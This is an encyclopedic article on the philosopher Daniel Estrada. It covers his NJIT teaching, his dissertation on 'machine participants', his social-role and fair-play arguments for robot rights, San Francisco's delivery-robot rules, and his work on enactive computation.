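# Daniel Estrada, philosopher of technology and AI: career and work

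## Career, teaching and public writing

Daniel Estrada is a philosopher of technology who teaches at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT). He writes about artificial intelligence, particularly whether machines such as delivery robots and automated social media accounts can count as participants in social life, and what people would owe them if so. He received his doctorate in philosophy from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2014, and has since published on value alignment, robot rights, machine consciousness and the ideas behind AI ethics. He has also argued many of the same questions in public under the handle @eripsa.

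### Background to the work

In *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018), Estrada explained that value alignment researchers try to design AI systems that act in accordance with human values, rather than derive right action from first principles, which is presumably harder. A machine can fail at this without having a mind. The standard example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imagined automaton that threatens humanity merely by pursuing its one goal of making paperclips.

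The robot rights debate concerns whether robots and other artificial agents should have legal or moral protections. Historically, it has centered on personhood, meaning whether a machine could think or tell right from wrong. In 2018, Estrada reported a consensus among scholars that no existing robot qualified as a person. Some defenders of robot rights therefore have future machines in mind, while others, including Estrada, look for grounds that do not depend on personhood. Opponents reply that robots are property and that property law already protects them enough.

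The Turing test is Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. A machine passes if the judge cannot identify it after a few minutes, and people usually take passing as a sign of intelligence. Many philosophers reject the test, arguing that something could imitate a thinker perfectly without thinking. Estrada defends it with an unusual interpretation, as a safeguard against the judge's prejudice.

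### Education and appointments

According to NJIT's staff directory, *Professional/Instructional Staff*, Estrada earned a B.A. in philosophy and a B.S. in computer science from the University of California, Riverside, in 2003, and a master's in philosophy from Illinois in 2005.

He stayed at Illinois for the doctorate. By his own account, he began the project in 2007 under the working title it kept, *Rethinking Machines: Artificial Intelligence beyond the Philosophy of Mind*. He had a complete first draft by January 2014 and planned to defend it that July. The university's record of the dissertation gives August 2014 as the graduation date. Jonathan Waskan directed the research and chaired the doctoral committee, whose other members were Daniel Z. Korman, Steven J. Wagner and Andrew P. Arana. The dissertation argues that some machines are participants in social practices and not merely tools,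 a thesis that recurs in nearly everything he has written since. Estrada waived his copyright in the text, so anyone may copy or reuse it.

The NJIT directory lists Estrada as "University Lecturer, Humanities (2015)". The year matches none of his degrees, so it is most likely when he was appointed, about a year after his doctorate. *Our People*, the staff page of an NJIT research centre directed by the philosopher J. Britt Holbrook, lists him as Senior Lecturer in the Department of Humanities and Social Sciences and the centre's Assistant Director. The centre's other members work on topics including academic integrity, chemical process safety and engineering education. The senior title is probably the later one, though neither page is dated. The directory as a whole is fairly recent, since it includes a colleague whose doctorate dates from 2024, but individual entries in such lists often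 go uncorrected for years.

Estrada probably still teaches at NJIT in 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The latest firm evidence is a syllabus for autumn 2025, and no 2026 syllabus has been found. The *New Jersey Institute of Technology Department of Humanities* page on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, still lists his publications alongside a colleague's 2026 article. This is weak evidence, since a profile of this kind stays up until someone removes it.

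Estrada has also taught at the Princeton site of the Center for Talented Youth (CTY), a Johns Hopkins University programme for academically advanced school pupils. This information comes from his acknowledgements, which do not give the years he taught there. In the 2018 paper on service robots, he thanked his "HTEC students at CTY:Princeton" and the participants in his AI and Autonomy seminars at NJIT. In *Human supremacy as posthuman risk* (2020), he thanked students and colleagues at both places.

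### Courses

Estrada teaches engineering ethics, AI ethics and the philosophy of mind at NJIT. The course closest to his own research is Minds and Machines. In its spring 2025 syllabus, *STS 351 Minds and Machines*, he divided the fifteen lessons into three units.

The first unit, "Thinking machines", covers the history of automation, then logic, Turing machines and neural networks, and ends with a lesson on Turing and Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's calculating engines in the nineteenth century. The history lesson starts with the politics of computing, with readings from the collection *Your Computer Is on Fire* and from Ruha Benjamin's *Race after Technology*. For the lesson on Turing machines, Estrada pairs Turing's famous 1950 paper with his much less familiar 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine. That lecture is the source of the phrase "fair play" for machines,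 on which Estrada bases his own interpretation of Turing.

The second unit, "Mechanisms of mind", covers what it takes for something to be organised, alive, sentient or capable of understanding. The readings mix philosophy with biology, and include Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat, Peter Godfrey-Smith's books on octopuses and other animals, and Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. They also include three of Estrada's own works: *Conscious Enactive Computation* (2018) in the lesson on autonomy, *AIdeal* (2023) in the one on sentience and *Can a robot hand grasp?* (2024) in the one on understanding.

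The third unit, on AI ethics, covers algorithmic bias, autonomous weapons and vehicles, and creativity and copyright, then spends two lessons on robots. Lesson 13, "Robot rights", opens with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the US Bill of Rights, so that students see examples of rights before asking who might hold them. David Gunkel and John Danaher write about the question in a sympathetic or exploratory way. Joanna Bryson and her co-authors oppose legal personality for machines, and a 2024 paper by Abeba Birhane and colleagues sets out to debunk robot rights "metaphysically, ethically, and legally". Lesson 14, "Ethical treatment of robots", turns from rights to conduct. It includes Kate Darling on legal protection for social robots, a study of people bullying a service robot in the street, and Bryson's essay "Robots should be slaves". Estrada also assigns his own 2020 paper,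 whose main target is Bryson's essay, so students can check his account of Bryson against the original.

Much of the assessment is spoken. Students post at least 300 words of notes on each lesson's reading, present one text to the class and, at the end of each unit, record an hour-long group conversation that Estrada calls a podcast. They also write an encyclopedia entry on a single concept and a final paper of seven to ten pages. Estrada told students that he had reorganised the class around discussion and presentations to discourage them from using AI text generators. Anyone who used one had to identify the generated text, cite the version and the dates, and attach their full prompt history.

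By the autumn Estrada had rebuilt the course. The new syllabus, also called *STS 351 Minds and Machines* (2025), has two units instead of three. The first is now a crash course in the philosophy of mind, which covers the problem of other minds near the start, and the second goes from the nature of computation to AI ethics. Robot rights is covered in a single lesson, the last before the wrap-up. One long essay, written in four instalments, replaces the encyclopedia entry and the final paper.

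His AI ethics seminar, HSS 404, is more practical. Estrada taught it in the spring of 2024 (*HSS 404* syllabus, 2024) and again a year later. In the 2025 version of *HSS 404*, he first takes students with no background in computer science through the history of computing and neural networks, then through recent literature on justice, policy and algorithmic audits. For the midterm, each student tests generative AI models for mistakes and biases and writes up the results. In the last third of the term, students work in groups to audit a popular AI application. They prepare a social impact assessment, a testing schedule and a chart of how the system might fail, and at the end the class drafts guidelines for safe use. The seminar has no separate lesson on robot rights and focuses on inspecting AI systems on behalf of the people they affect.

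Estrada has taught at least one other course on the subject. In *STS 375 AI and the Human Mind* (autumn 2023), he asked what it means for a machine to know something and what the answer implies for human knowledge.

### Blog, videos and social media

Estrada was writing for the public before he joined NJIT. On 15 January 2014, he published *Rethinking Machines part 1* (2014) on his blog, Digital Interface. It was the first of a planned series that would set out his dissertation step by step while he revised it for the defence. It was about the dual natures view, which holds that an artifact is a physical object whose function depends on human intentions. He supplied citations and, where he could, copies of the sources, hoping others would find them useful. He also pointed readers to earlier posts in which he had tried out parts of his interpretation of Turing.

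In the spring of 2017, Estrada moved to video with Made of Robots, a series on the philosophy of technology streamed on Google's Hangouts on Air. In the first episode, "Robot rights: cheap, yo!", he argued that some existing robots deserve protections because of the social roles they fill, whether or not they are conscious. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, reviewed it that June on his blog in *The Social Role Defense of Robot Rights* (2017). He called the episode "terrific", though he was not persuaded by everything in it, and Estrada replied to an anonymous critic in the comments. Estrada wrote there that a threat to ban delivery robots in San Francisco had come the day after he published the video, and he linked to a *Wired* report from May 2017, which helps date the episode. Eight years later, it was still on his reading list for STS 351.

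Estrada has used the handle @eripsa on Twitter (now X), Mastodon and the blogging site Medium, where he published "Sophia and her critics", an essay on the humanoid robot Sophia, in 2018. A copy of his profile text survives on the *eripsa* page of upcarta, a site that collects links and posts. It begins "robot. made of robots.", carries the hashtag #botALLY, and then adds that away from the keyboard he is Dr. Daniel Estrada, who works on philosophy of mind and technology ethics at NJIT. The joke fits his view that machines already belong to the community. The acknowledgements of the 2018 paper on service robots also list @eripsabot alongside philosophers and friends. The name suggests an automated account that ran beside his own, though Estrada does not explain there what it did.

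In April 2023 he used the account to complain that people were mocking robot rights during "the biggest pro-social bot purge in history", probably a reference to Twitter's decision that spring to end the free access that many harmless automated accounts depended on. In June he wrote about the quarrel between AI ethics researchers, who tend to study present harms, and AI safety researchers, who tend to worry about future ones. He wrote that building bridges between them was a worthy cause, but that it was a mistake to treat the division as a theoretical disagreement or a mere difference of focus.

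### Main works

Estrada has published little, and much of it is outside journals. In 2018 he listed a joint work with the philosopher Samir Chopra, "Does a robot ban violate robot rights? A social-role analysis", as in progress. The dates below are for publication or first posting. Sources differ on the date of the paper on service robots because it has a 2017 copyright line but first appeared online in March 2018.

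- 2013: *Gaming the Attention Economy* (with Jon Lawhead)
- 2014: *Rethinking Machines: Artificial Intelligence beyond the Philosophy of Mind* (dissertation)
- 2017: *Robot rights: cheap, yo!* (video)
- 2018: *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*
- 2018: *Sophia and her critics* (essay on Medium)
- 2018: *Conscious Enactive Computation*
- 2020: *Human supremacy as posthuman risk*
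- 2023: *AIdeal: Sentience and Ideology*
- 2024: *Can a robot hand grasp?*

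## Doctoral work at Illinois: machines as participants, 2007 to 2014

In his dissertation, Estrada argued that philosophers were wrong to approach artificial intelligence as a question about the mind. Philosophers of the 1970s and 1980s had mostly done so, asking whether a computer could understand a sentence or be conscious. Estrada wrote in *Rethinking Machines part 1* that AI mainly challenges our understanding of technology, including the many machines that are nothing like minds but share the world with us.

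### From minds to technology

Estrada described the older debate in an October 2013 blog post, *Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines*, which he called a chapter. Philosophers had good reason to take computers seriously. Daniel Dennett argued that the mere existence of computers proved that a brute mechanism could have abilities once credited only to minds. Critics such as Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle replied that computers had no grasp of meaning, no conscious access to their surroundings and no emotion. The critics had trouble saying exactly what was missing, while the machines improved slowly. By the early 1990s, in Estrada's account, both camps were claiming victory and the debate had stalled.

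Both camps compared computers with people. That comparison suits military drones and Mars rovers poorly, because nobody thinks these machines have minds in any ordinary sense. Yet military agencies and ethics boards were already calling them autonomous, and by October 2008 unmanned aircraft had flown more than 500,000 hours in support of American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Estrada holds that whether a drone is autonomous depends on how its behaviour relates to the people who design and operate it.

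In his dissertation's abstract, Estrada wrote that people extend their minds through technology in two ways, by designing artifacts and by using them. He set out to show that design and use do not account for everything meaningful that artifacts do. Otherwise, he argued, the philosophy of technology would depend entirely on a theory of mind.

### Why the dual natures view makes every machine a tool

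Estrada argued against the dual natures view of artifacts. Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers, whom he treats as its most explicit defenders, write that an artifact's functions "refer to human intentionality", meaning roughly what people have in mind. They hold that nonliving physical objects have no function until people give them one. On this view, physics can explain why a bread knife cuts, but only somebody's purpose can explain why it is *for* cutting bread. Lynne Rudder Baker similarly writes, "Unlike natural objects, artefacts have natures, essences, that depend on mental activity."

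To show what the view commits its defenders to, Estrada defined three terms in *Rethinking Machines part 1*:

- An **artifact** is any product of human construction, including things without a function, such as waste or atmospheric carbon.
- A **machine** is any artifact with a function. Cars, hammers and bridges all count.
- A **tool** is a machine whose function depends on human mental activity.

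On the dual natures view, an artifact may have no function, but any function it does have must come from a human mind, so every machine is a tool. Estrada could refute this with a single machine whose function cannot be explained by its dependence on a human mind. He called such machines "machine participants."

Estrada planned to find machine participants by elimination. A machine might get its function from its maker's intentions or from those of a user, who can use it in ways the maker never considered, as when someone props a door open with a chair. He proposed to examine design and use in turn and show that neither explains what a machine participant does. The plan works only if functions can't depend on minds in any other way, but Estrada called these the two "primary" ways, which leaves room for others. For example, a whole community might sustain a function that has no particular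 designer or user behind it.

Estrada gave no worked example in the post, but a hammer can illustrate the definitions. It is an artifact because people made it, and a machine because it drives nails. That function comes from its maker, who shaped it for the purpose. If someone uses it as a paperweight, that function comes from the user. In both cases a human mind explains the function, so the hammer is a tool.

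Suppose that a program has learned draughts by playing thousands of games against itself, and beats its programmers with a move none of them would have considered. The program is still an artifact and a machine. The programmers wanted it to win, which explains why it plays at all, but they did not choose the move. A person playing against the program has to answer its move, rather than use it as a carpenter uses a hammer. Whether the move was good depends on the rules of draughts, which neither she nor the programmers invented. The program fills the role of a player, which is close to what Estrada means by a participant. In his abstract, he describes a participant as an active, though often unrecognised, member of a community.

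For Estrada, a machine could be a participant without doing anything that people do by thinking, such as playing draughts. He complained that the classic debate had covered only the few machine participants that reproduce some important feature of the human mind, and had largely left out how other semi-autonomous machines might affect social life.

### The technological irrelevancy thesis

Estrada also thought the classic debate was hard to reconcile with the dual natures view. In 1980, Searle distinguished weak AI, in which the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, from strong AI, in which a suitably programmed computer really is a mind. He accepted weak AI and rejected strong AI. The same year, John Haugeland imagined a working model of thought specified as a computational structure. He wrote that electronics and programming would probably be the easiest way to build it, and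 that this was "the only relevance of the technology".

Estrada called the underlying idea the technological irrelevancy thesis. It holds that we treat a machine as an artifact unless it is a mind, in which case we treat it as a mind and it no longer matters that somebody built it. He compared this with the human body. A person can receive an artificial heart without becoming a different sort of thing, so being made of flesh seems incidental to being a person.

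On the dual natures view, an artifact's dependence on human minds is part of its essence. Yet the irrelevancy thesis seems to let a sufficiently mindlike machine stop being essentially an artifact and become essentially a mind. Kroes and Meijers don't explain how that could happen.

This is a challenge for anyone who accepts both ideas, but it does not show that the dual natures view is the one to give up. Its defenders could say that a thinking computer would still be an artifact, and that its makers' purposes would still be part of what it is. They could also read Haugeland as claiming only that electronics do not matter to an explanation of thought. Electronics might still matter to other questions, such as who is responsible for the machine. Estrada's stronger point is that Searle and Haugeland left no category between tools and minds, and most of the machines that interested him belong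 in one.

### Does a program's function still come from its makers?

The obvious reply to Estrada is that people wrote the draughts program, chose its learning method and wanted it to win. However surprising its moves, its function still comes from them. In *Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines*, Estrada called the general form of this reply machine autonomy skepticism, and found its clearest statement in Lovelace's remark that Babbage's engine had "no pretensions to originate anything". He set out the argument in three steps:

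1. Machines can do only what we order them to do.
2. Therefore, what they do derives entirely from human orders.
3. Therefore, machines are not autonomous.

Estrada wanted to undermine the first claim and the inference from it to the second. He did not challenge the final step because it depends on what autonomy is, and he did not want to defend a particular theory of autonomy.

He took Lovelace more seriously than the usual critics of AI because she conceded more. If understanding is just causal interactions between neurons, and an engineer reproduces those interactions in a computer, Lovelace could agree that the computer understands and still hold that it does so only because the engineer arranged it. No technical advance can refute her, since every improved machine is another artifact. Estrada acknowledged that her position also has a practical attraction, because if a drone is a tool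 like any other, its operator or designer is responsible for what it does.

Estrada looked to Turing for an answer. He thought Lovelace's point was that machines depend on their makers. Readers usually take her dispute with Turing to be about what people can know or predict of a machine, but Estrada thought a machine could surprise its makers and still depend on them completely. He read Turing's reply as an attack on the idea that artifacts are dependent by nature, and thought later work on machine learning supported that attack. In the 2013 post he announced this argument but did not develop it, and the post ends as he turns to the relationship between artifacts and their designers.

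In *Child machines* (2017), Proudfoot explains that Turing imagined training a simple machine until it could modify its own instructions and make its own choices. A teacher does not claim credit for discoveries a child makes independently, and Turing thought the same should hold for the machine. By this standard, programmers cannot claim credit for every good move their program makes.

The comparison has limits. The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation* distinguishes operational autonomy, which a pupil has once she has mastered long division, from the more demanding creative autonomy. A program that plays well without help clearly has the operational kind, but Lovelace was talking about originating something, which may take more than playing well. A child is also not an artifact, and Kroes and Meijers exempt living things from their claim about functions.

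Learning weakens the second step of Lovelace's argument. The program's moves depend on the games it has played as well as on its instructions, so it is misleading to say that they derive entirely from human orders. But the dual natures view is about the program's function, not its behaviour, so a defender can grant that nobody chose the move and still insist that the program is for playing draughts because people wanted it to be.

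To resist this, Estrada has to say that a machine can get a function from its role in a practice. His opponent can then point out that people invented draughts and keep it going, so the function still depends on human minds, just many instead of one. This is probably the hardest objection to the argument, because Estrada's participants take part in *social* practices, and it is people with purposes who make those practices social.

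### The network-theory half

Estrada's best resource against that objection was network theory, which represents a system as a set of agents and the connections between them. In the abstract, he proposed using it to study systems of many interacting agents without framing everything around human minds. For example, a researcher could trace how messages pass among people and automated accounts, and see which accounts keep a group connected, without first deciding which of them can think. Estrada argued that this approach would allow scientific and philosophical study of large systems of people and technology, and he expected it to suggest new ways to design, manage and maintain them.

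This would show that researchers can describe a machine's role without mentioning anyone's intentions, but not that the role is independent of those intentions. For example, a map of who telephones whom leaves out why people call, but nobody would call without a reason. Network theory therefore supports Estrada's method better than it supports his claim about what machines are.

The place of network theory in the project may have changed near the end. In January 2014, Estrada described one half of the thesis as a critique of the dual natures view and the other as an interpretation of Turing's plea for fair play, a subject he returned to in 2018. He did not mention network theory. In the abstract of the finished dissertation, he discusses network theory after Turing and does not use the phrase "dual natures", though he still rejects a mind-dependent approach to technology.

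### "Gaming the Attention Economy"

Estrada and Jonathan Lawhead, then at Columbia University, had already written about large systems of people and machines. They wrote about human computation, in which a digital system solves a difficult problem by having people do part of the work. One example is FoldIt, a game whose puzzles correspond to problems in protein folding.

In *Gaming the Attention Economy* (2013), Estrada and Lawhead were most interested in what they called natural human computation, which draws on things people already do. Their model was the ant colony, which has no leader and solves its problems through the ordinary behaviour of ants responding to one another. The human equivalent would disturb people as little as possible. They classed FoldIt as disruptive because players have to stop what they are doing and concentrate on the game. Their example of a stable case was researchers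 predicting the results of an *American Idol* vote from existing tweets, which required nothing extra of anyone.

Their proposed application was Swarm!, a game for Google's Glass headset. Gizmodo's *New game creates a hive mind out of Google Glass users* reported on it during its development. Players belonged to ant colonies and left coloured trails on a shared map as they went about their day. Trails grew stronger where people passed often and faded where they did not. Crossing another player's trail set off an event in the game, even long after that player had left. Anyone who wanted to play more actively could photograph a busy place and change the map around it.

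The authors contrasted this with Ingress, another location-based game, in which Google had chosen the important sites, so players' movements revealed little about where they would otherwise go. Swarm! players would make the map themselves, and people could use it to answer questions nobody had set out to study. For instance, a traveller who needed a power socket at an airport could check the map for people clustering near the walls.

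Estrada and Lawhead's larger ambition was economic. They borrowed the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's idea that money is a primitive form of memory, a limited record of past dealings between people, and suggested that a detailed record of what people use and attend to might serve the same purpose better. In one of their examples, a player drops off a spare light bulb for a neighbour on her way to work and earns standing in the game instead of cash. In another, years of records show who normally drives a car on Wednesday mornings, which helps settle a dispute over it without relying on property law.

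They offered this as a design and had no results from players, and some of it is hard to accept. A record of who usually drives a car does not show who is entitled to it, since a habitual borrower would look like an owner. They also expected an attention economy to have no concentrations of power, though they admitted it would need widespread tracking of people's locations and identities. Swarm! was to have fading trails and privacy zones around players' homes, but the full system would collect far more, and whoever ran it could gain a good deal of power. They argued that attempts to game the system would strengthen it, because a player who tags a busy street for her own advantage also improves the map, but that would not hold for someone who laid false trails.

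The chapter shares the dissertation's method of looking for order in local interactions among people, devices and places, and the dissertation lists "human computation" among its keywords. Estrada and Lawhead also imagined objects responding to one another, such as a television that mutes itself when the telephone rings. But the chapter does not supply the counterexample Estrada needed, because the trails in Swarm! measure the value of things by how people use them. By his own account, use is one of the two ways a machine's function can depend on a human mind.

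## Fair play, robot rights and conscious machines, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 Estrada turned from asking whether machines can take part in social life to asking what people owe the ones that do. He argued first from the social roles of existing robots, then from Turing's plea for fair play. At the end of 2018 he took up the question of whether a computer could be conscious, which he had set aside until then.

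### The social-role defence

In his review of the first Made of Robots episode, Schwitzgebel gave Estrada's argument two premises, from which the conclusion follows:

1. Some robots are already social participants, with a deep place in the social order.
2. Social participants of this kind deserve respect and substantial protections, whether or not they can feel joy or suffering.
3. Therefore, some existing robots deserve respect and substantial protections.

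Estrada called these rights "cheap" because a robot needs no consciousness or feelings to qualify, and perhaps no cognitive processing at all.

To support the second premise, Estrada argued that people treat a corpse with respect although it feels nothing, and that there is something creepy about abusing a teddy bear. Schwitzgebel pointed out that these reactions make sense even if neither object has rights of its own. Mistreating a corpse may wrong the person who died or their relatives. Abusing a teddy bear may harm the child who owns it or reveal something unpleasant about the abuser.

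Schwitzgebel then suggested cases that better support Estrada's argument. Destroying a flag, a park or a historic building can harm a whole society, not only the owner. He thought the same was arguably true of hitchBOT, a robot that hitchhiked across Canada before pranksters destroyed it in Philadelphia. Its makers lost their property, and the enthusiasts following its journey also lost something.

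Still, a flag can deserve respect without having rights in any strong sense. Schwitzgebel saw one relevant difference in that robots act, at least in the sense that it is reasonable to treat them as if they had beliefs and goals, but he was unsure whether this was enough. He was inclined to think that if today's robots deserve any rights, those rights derive from human practices, as a flag's do, and that Estrada would need a further argument to show that robots matter in themselves.

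An anonymous commenter objected that a light timer can "act" too, and that property law already protected hitchBOT as it does a parked car. Estrada replied that he was not defending rights for every machine. He would call a thermostat a social agent, but it does nothing that calls for protection. A delivery robot, however, works in public and may need some standing to operate there. He added that social roles are extrinsic, meaning they depend on a thing's relations to others and not on what goes on inside it.

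This answers the commenter better than it answers Schwitzgebel. Property law protects an owner against vandals but gives her no claim against a city that bans her robot from the pavement, so it doesn't cover every case. But if a robot's rights depend on its role, and people decide which roles exist, then Schwitzgebel seems right to call those rights derivative. Estrada could accept this and say that derivative protections are still worth having. But these protections seem unable to rule out a ban, because a city that removes robots from its streets also removes the role their rights depend on.

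### Turing's plea for fair play

In his 2018 paper on service robots, Estrada looked to Turing for a more general principle. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society, Turing (1947) answered an argument that no machine could be intelligent. The argument starts from a result in logic that, for some formal systems, no machine can separate all provable formulas from unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. A human mathematician, according to the argument, would search for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually.

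Turing replied that "fair play must be given to the machine". Its makers could arrange for it to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques, and people readily give them another chance, but the machine "would probably be allowed no mercy". He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

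Turing then extended the plea to learning. Even a mathematician with long training adds little to human knowledge, so nobody should expect a machine to work out a great deal alone. It needs contact with people to adapt to their standards, and Turing thought chess might be a good way to provide that contact.

Estrada read Turing as objecting to a double standard. Critics notice that machines cannot do certain things, and infer that people can do things machines cannot. This does not follow, since people may have limits of their own. Estrada also thought Turing had a reason for believing in machine intelligence that did not involve imitation. If the brain is a machine that thinks, and a digital computer can do the work of any other machine, then a digital computer can think.

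Estrada was too quick to call this argument "both valid and sound". Turing showed that a universal machine can carry out any computation that another computing machine can. The argument also assumes that the brain's work is computation of this kind, and that doing the same work is enough for thinking. Searle denied the second assumption. Fair play doesn't depend on either one because, as Estrada pointed out, people can judge a machine unfairly even if it does not think.

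### A fair trial instead of a benchmark

Estrada used the 1947 passage to reinterpret the Turing test. Under the usual interpretation, which he called the benchmark reading, passing the test is a sign of intelligence.

The Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000, applies the same benchmark to morality. A machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a human in a conversation about moral actions. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the test in 2016, partly because they saw an "unbridgeable gulf" between imitating a moral agent and being one. Estrada answered that the test might still be useful for value alignment, which does not require genuine moral agents.

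In his own fair play reading, Estrada drops imitation as the goal. A machine passes when it meets the same standards that people use to judge a human at the same task. Conversation matters only because people often judge one another's intelligence by it. Hiding the machine keeps the judge's prejudice from affecting the result, much as a screen does at an orchestral audition.

This changes what counts as a proper test. People do not usually suspect one another of merely imitating thought, so a judge who raises that suspicion only about machines may be changing the standard. Estrada also thought hostile interrogation was unfair, because an intelligent person might do badly under it. But he did not think every difference in standards was wrong. People might reasonably expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, and here the principle only draws attention to the use of two standards.

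Later scholarship gives this reading some support. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) traces the Turing test back to a chess game in Turing's 1948 report, whose design already allowed for mistakes by intelligent machines and excluded irrelevant physical features. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing put machines and humans "on an equal footing", and that the demand for mastery of language came from his critics. In that paper's account, however, the machine must still answer questions indistinguishably from a human.

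The comparison with an audition fails here because the judge in the imitation game is trying to identify the human, not the best performer. A machine that converses brilliantly but is obviously a machine still loses. In experiments first reported in 2025, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a human character, but only 36% of the time without them, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The model had the same knowledge in both conditions, so the game seems to reward imitation more than skill at conversation.

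Estrada also concluded from Turing's remark about contact that alignment requires constraints on human behaviour as well as on machines. Alignment researchers mostly ask how to constrain machines, but Turing also asked people to judge machines fairly and let them interact with humans, even before the machines were intelligent.

This is plausible for machines that learn from people. A delivery robot will probably not learn how to pass pedestrians on a narrow pavement if nobody lets it try. But this gives people a reason to make room for the robot only if they want it there. Estrada granted that people do not want every machine to align with their standards, so a city needs more than fair play to decide which robots to admit.

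### Delivery robots in San Francisco

Estrada's main example was San Francisco's 2017 restrictions on delivery robots. The Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) began as a ban under which anyone who operated a robot on the sidewalk could be jailed for up to six months. The supervisors replaced the ban with permits for testing. The Public Works Code's *Autonomous Delivery Devices on Sidewalks* then allowed no more than nine robots in the city at a time. Each robot had to travel no faster than three miles per hour, give way to pedestrians and bicycles, and have a human operator within 30 feet.

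Estrada thought that comparing a delivery robot's mind with a person's was "at best mismatched, at worst insulting". He also rejected a comparison with service animals, which can suffer and help disabled people use public places, whereas delivery robots serve companies and their customers. He proposed looking instead at the task and the standards people already apply to anyone who performs it.

Estrada did not go through the city's rules one by one, but his principle can be applied to each. Human couriers on foot, like the robots, have to obey traffic signals and avoid knocking people over. The limit of three miles per hour, the supervisor walking alongside and the cap of nine robots in the city are double standards in Estrada's sense, because human couriers face no such restrictions.

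Some of these rules may be justified. A courier will usually notice a blind pedestrian and step aside, while an experimental robot may not, which is a good reason to keep an operator nearby. The cap of nine is harder to defend on the basis of the robots' performance, since it applies however well they behave, but the city could still defend it by arguing that pavements are crowded. People can use fair play to identify which rules need a defence, but they still have to decide whether the defence is good enough.

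Cities are still deciding how to treat delivery robots. In May 2026, Serve Robotics was hoping to launch commercially in San Francisco, according to ABC7 News' *San Jose cyclists may soon have to share bike lanes*. That October, a British campaign group demanded an outright ban on the robots, as Business Matters reported in *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026).

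### From agent to principal

Estrada drew his legal framework from *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), by Samir Chopra and Laurence White. In agency law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and has a duty to serve the principal's interests, as a lawyer does for a client. The agent's right to operate depends on whether it can represent the principal faithfully and on the scope of its role. For a delivery robot, the principal would presumably be the company that runs it, and the role would be to carry goods along the pavement.

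Estrada thought the same framework could cover self-driving cars and automated accounts that promote political candidates. In his view, deciding what a campaign's bot may say is a question of social policy, not engineering.

He left the details to a joint paper with Chopra on whether a robot ban violates robot rights. That paper does not seem to have been published. The sketch does not explain where a robot would get the right to use the pavement. Agency law explains how one party can act for another, but a human courier has the right to walk there as a member of the public, not through her employer. A robot has no such right, and a company cannot pass on a right to run robots there unless it has one.

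Estrada also worried that if rights come with social roles, robots in different roles will have different rights, which threatens the idea that rights are universal and inalienable. He feared that his proposal might look like a "3/5th compromise for robots". The phrase refers to the clause of the US Constitution that counted only three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress. He acknowledged that agency law makes the worry worse because it developed out of slavery and indentured servitude.

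He answered that an agent can also have full legal standing, since lawyers remain persons while they act for clients. Being a principal is a social role too, with its own standards. Once people make those standards explicit, a robot could meet them. It might first serve as a principal for other robots, perhaps as their manager, and eventually for itself.

Suppose a robot dispatcher manages twenty delivery robots. They follow its instructions but still serve the company's interests, so the dispatcher looks like an agent with subordinates. To be a principal itself, it would need interests of its own. Deciding whether it has any probably means asking whether things can go well or badly for it, which is close to the question about minds that the social-role defence was meant to avoid.

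Estrada could point out that corporations are principals without being conscious, and that the law could assign interests to a robot in the same way. But a corporation's interests usually trace back to people such as its shareholders, and a robot's might trace back only to its owner. *Debunking Robot Rights* warns that robot rights could help powerful companies escape responsibility. The comparison with lawyers doesn't help much either, because a lawyer is a person before she takes on a client. Estrada showed that agency law need not keep robots subordinate forever, but not how a robot would stop being subordinate.

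### "Conscious Enactive Computation"

None of these arguments required a conscious robot. In *Conscious Enactive Computation* (December 2018), Estrada examined a major obstacle to building one. Enactivism, a theory of mind based on biology, holds that living things build and maintain themselves through active engagement with a changing world, and that purpose and experience arise from this activity. Enactivists usually contrast organisms with computers, which turn inputs into outputs and do not build themselves.

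Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017), in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems*, argued that a computer could still be autonomous by the enactivists' own criteria. One criterion is closure, which means that a system's activity loops back on itself. A thermostat's loop closes when its heater warms the air that its sensor measures. If the heater is in a different house, the sensor affects the heater but the heater doesn't affect the sensor, so the loop stays open.

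They found a similar loop in a Turing machine, which has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. They treated the tape as the machine's environment. What the head writes can affect what it reads later, just as the heater affects the sensor.

Enactivists also require self-determination, meaning that a system's own structure determines how it responds. Villalobos and Dewhurst pointed out that a 0 on the tape does not determine what happens next, since a different machine might respond to the same 0 differently. The remaining criterion, precariousness, requires the system to depend on its own activity to keep going. Most computers get power regardless of what they compute, but Villalobos and Dewhurst imagined a mobile one that had to compute where to find its fuel. They claimed only that a computer can be autonomous, not that minds are computers.

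Estrada was sympathetic but thought the argument failed. The loop between head and tape exists at a single level, and a thermostat does not build its own parts. Organisms organise themselves at many levels, from the chemistry of cells upwards. Estrada read work by Matteo Mossio and colleagues as requiring at least two levels for real self-determination. He looked for another level inside the Turing machine, in the program that controls the head.

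That program is a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A minimal example has two states, A and B, and a head that stays over one square of tape:

| Current state | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | B |
| B | 1 | 0 | A |

When the machine starts in state A over a 0, it writes a 1 and moves to state B. It then reads that 1, replaces it with a 0 and returns to state A. Estrada called the route from A to B and back a closed path through state space, the set of states the machine can be in. The head and tape also form a loop, because the machine reads at its second step what it wrote at its first. On his account, this gives the machine closure at two levels.

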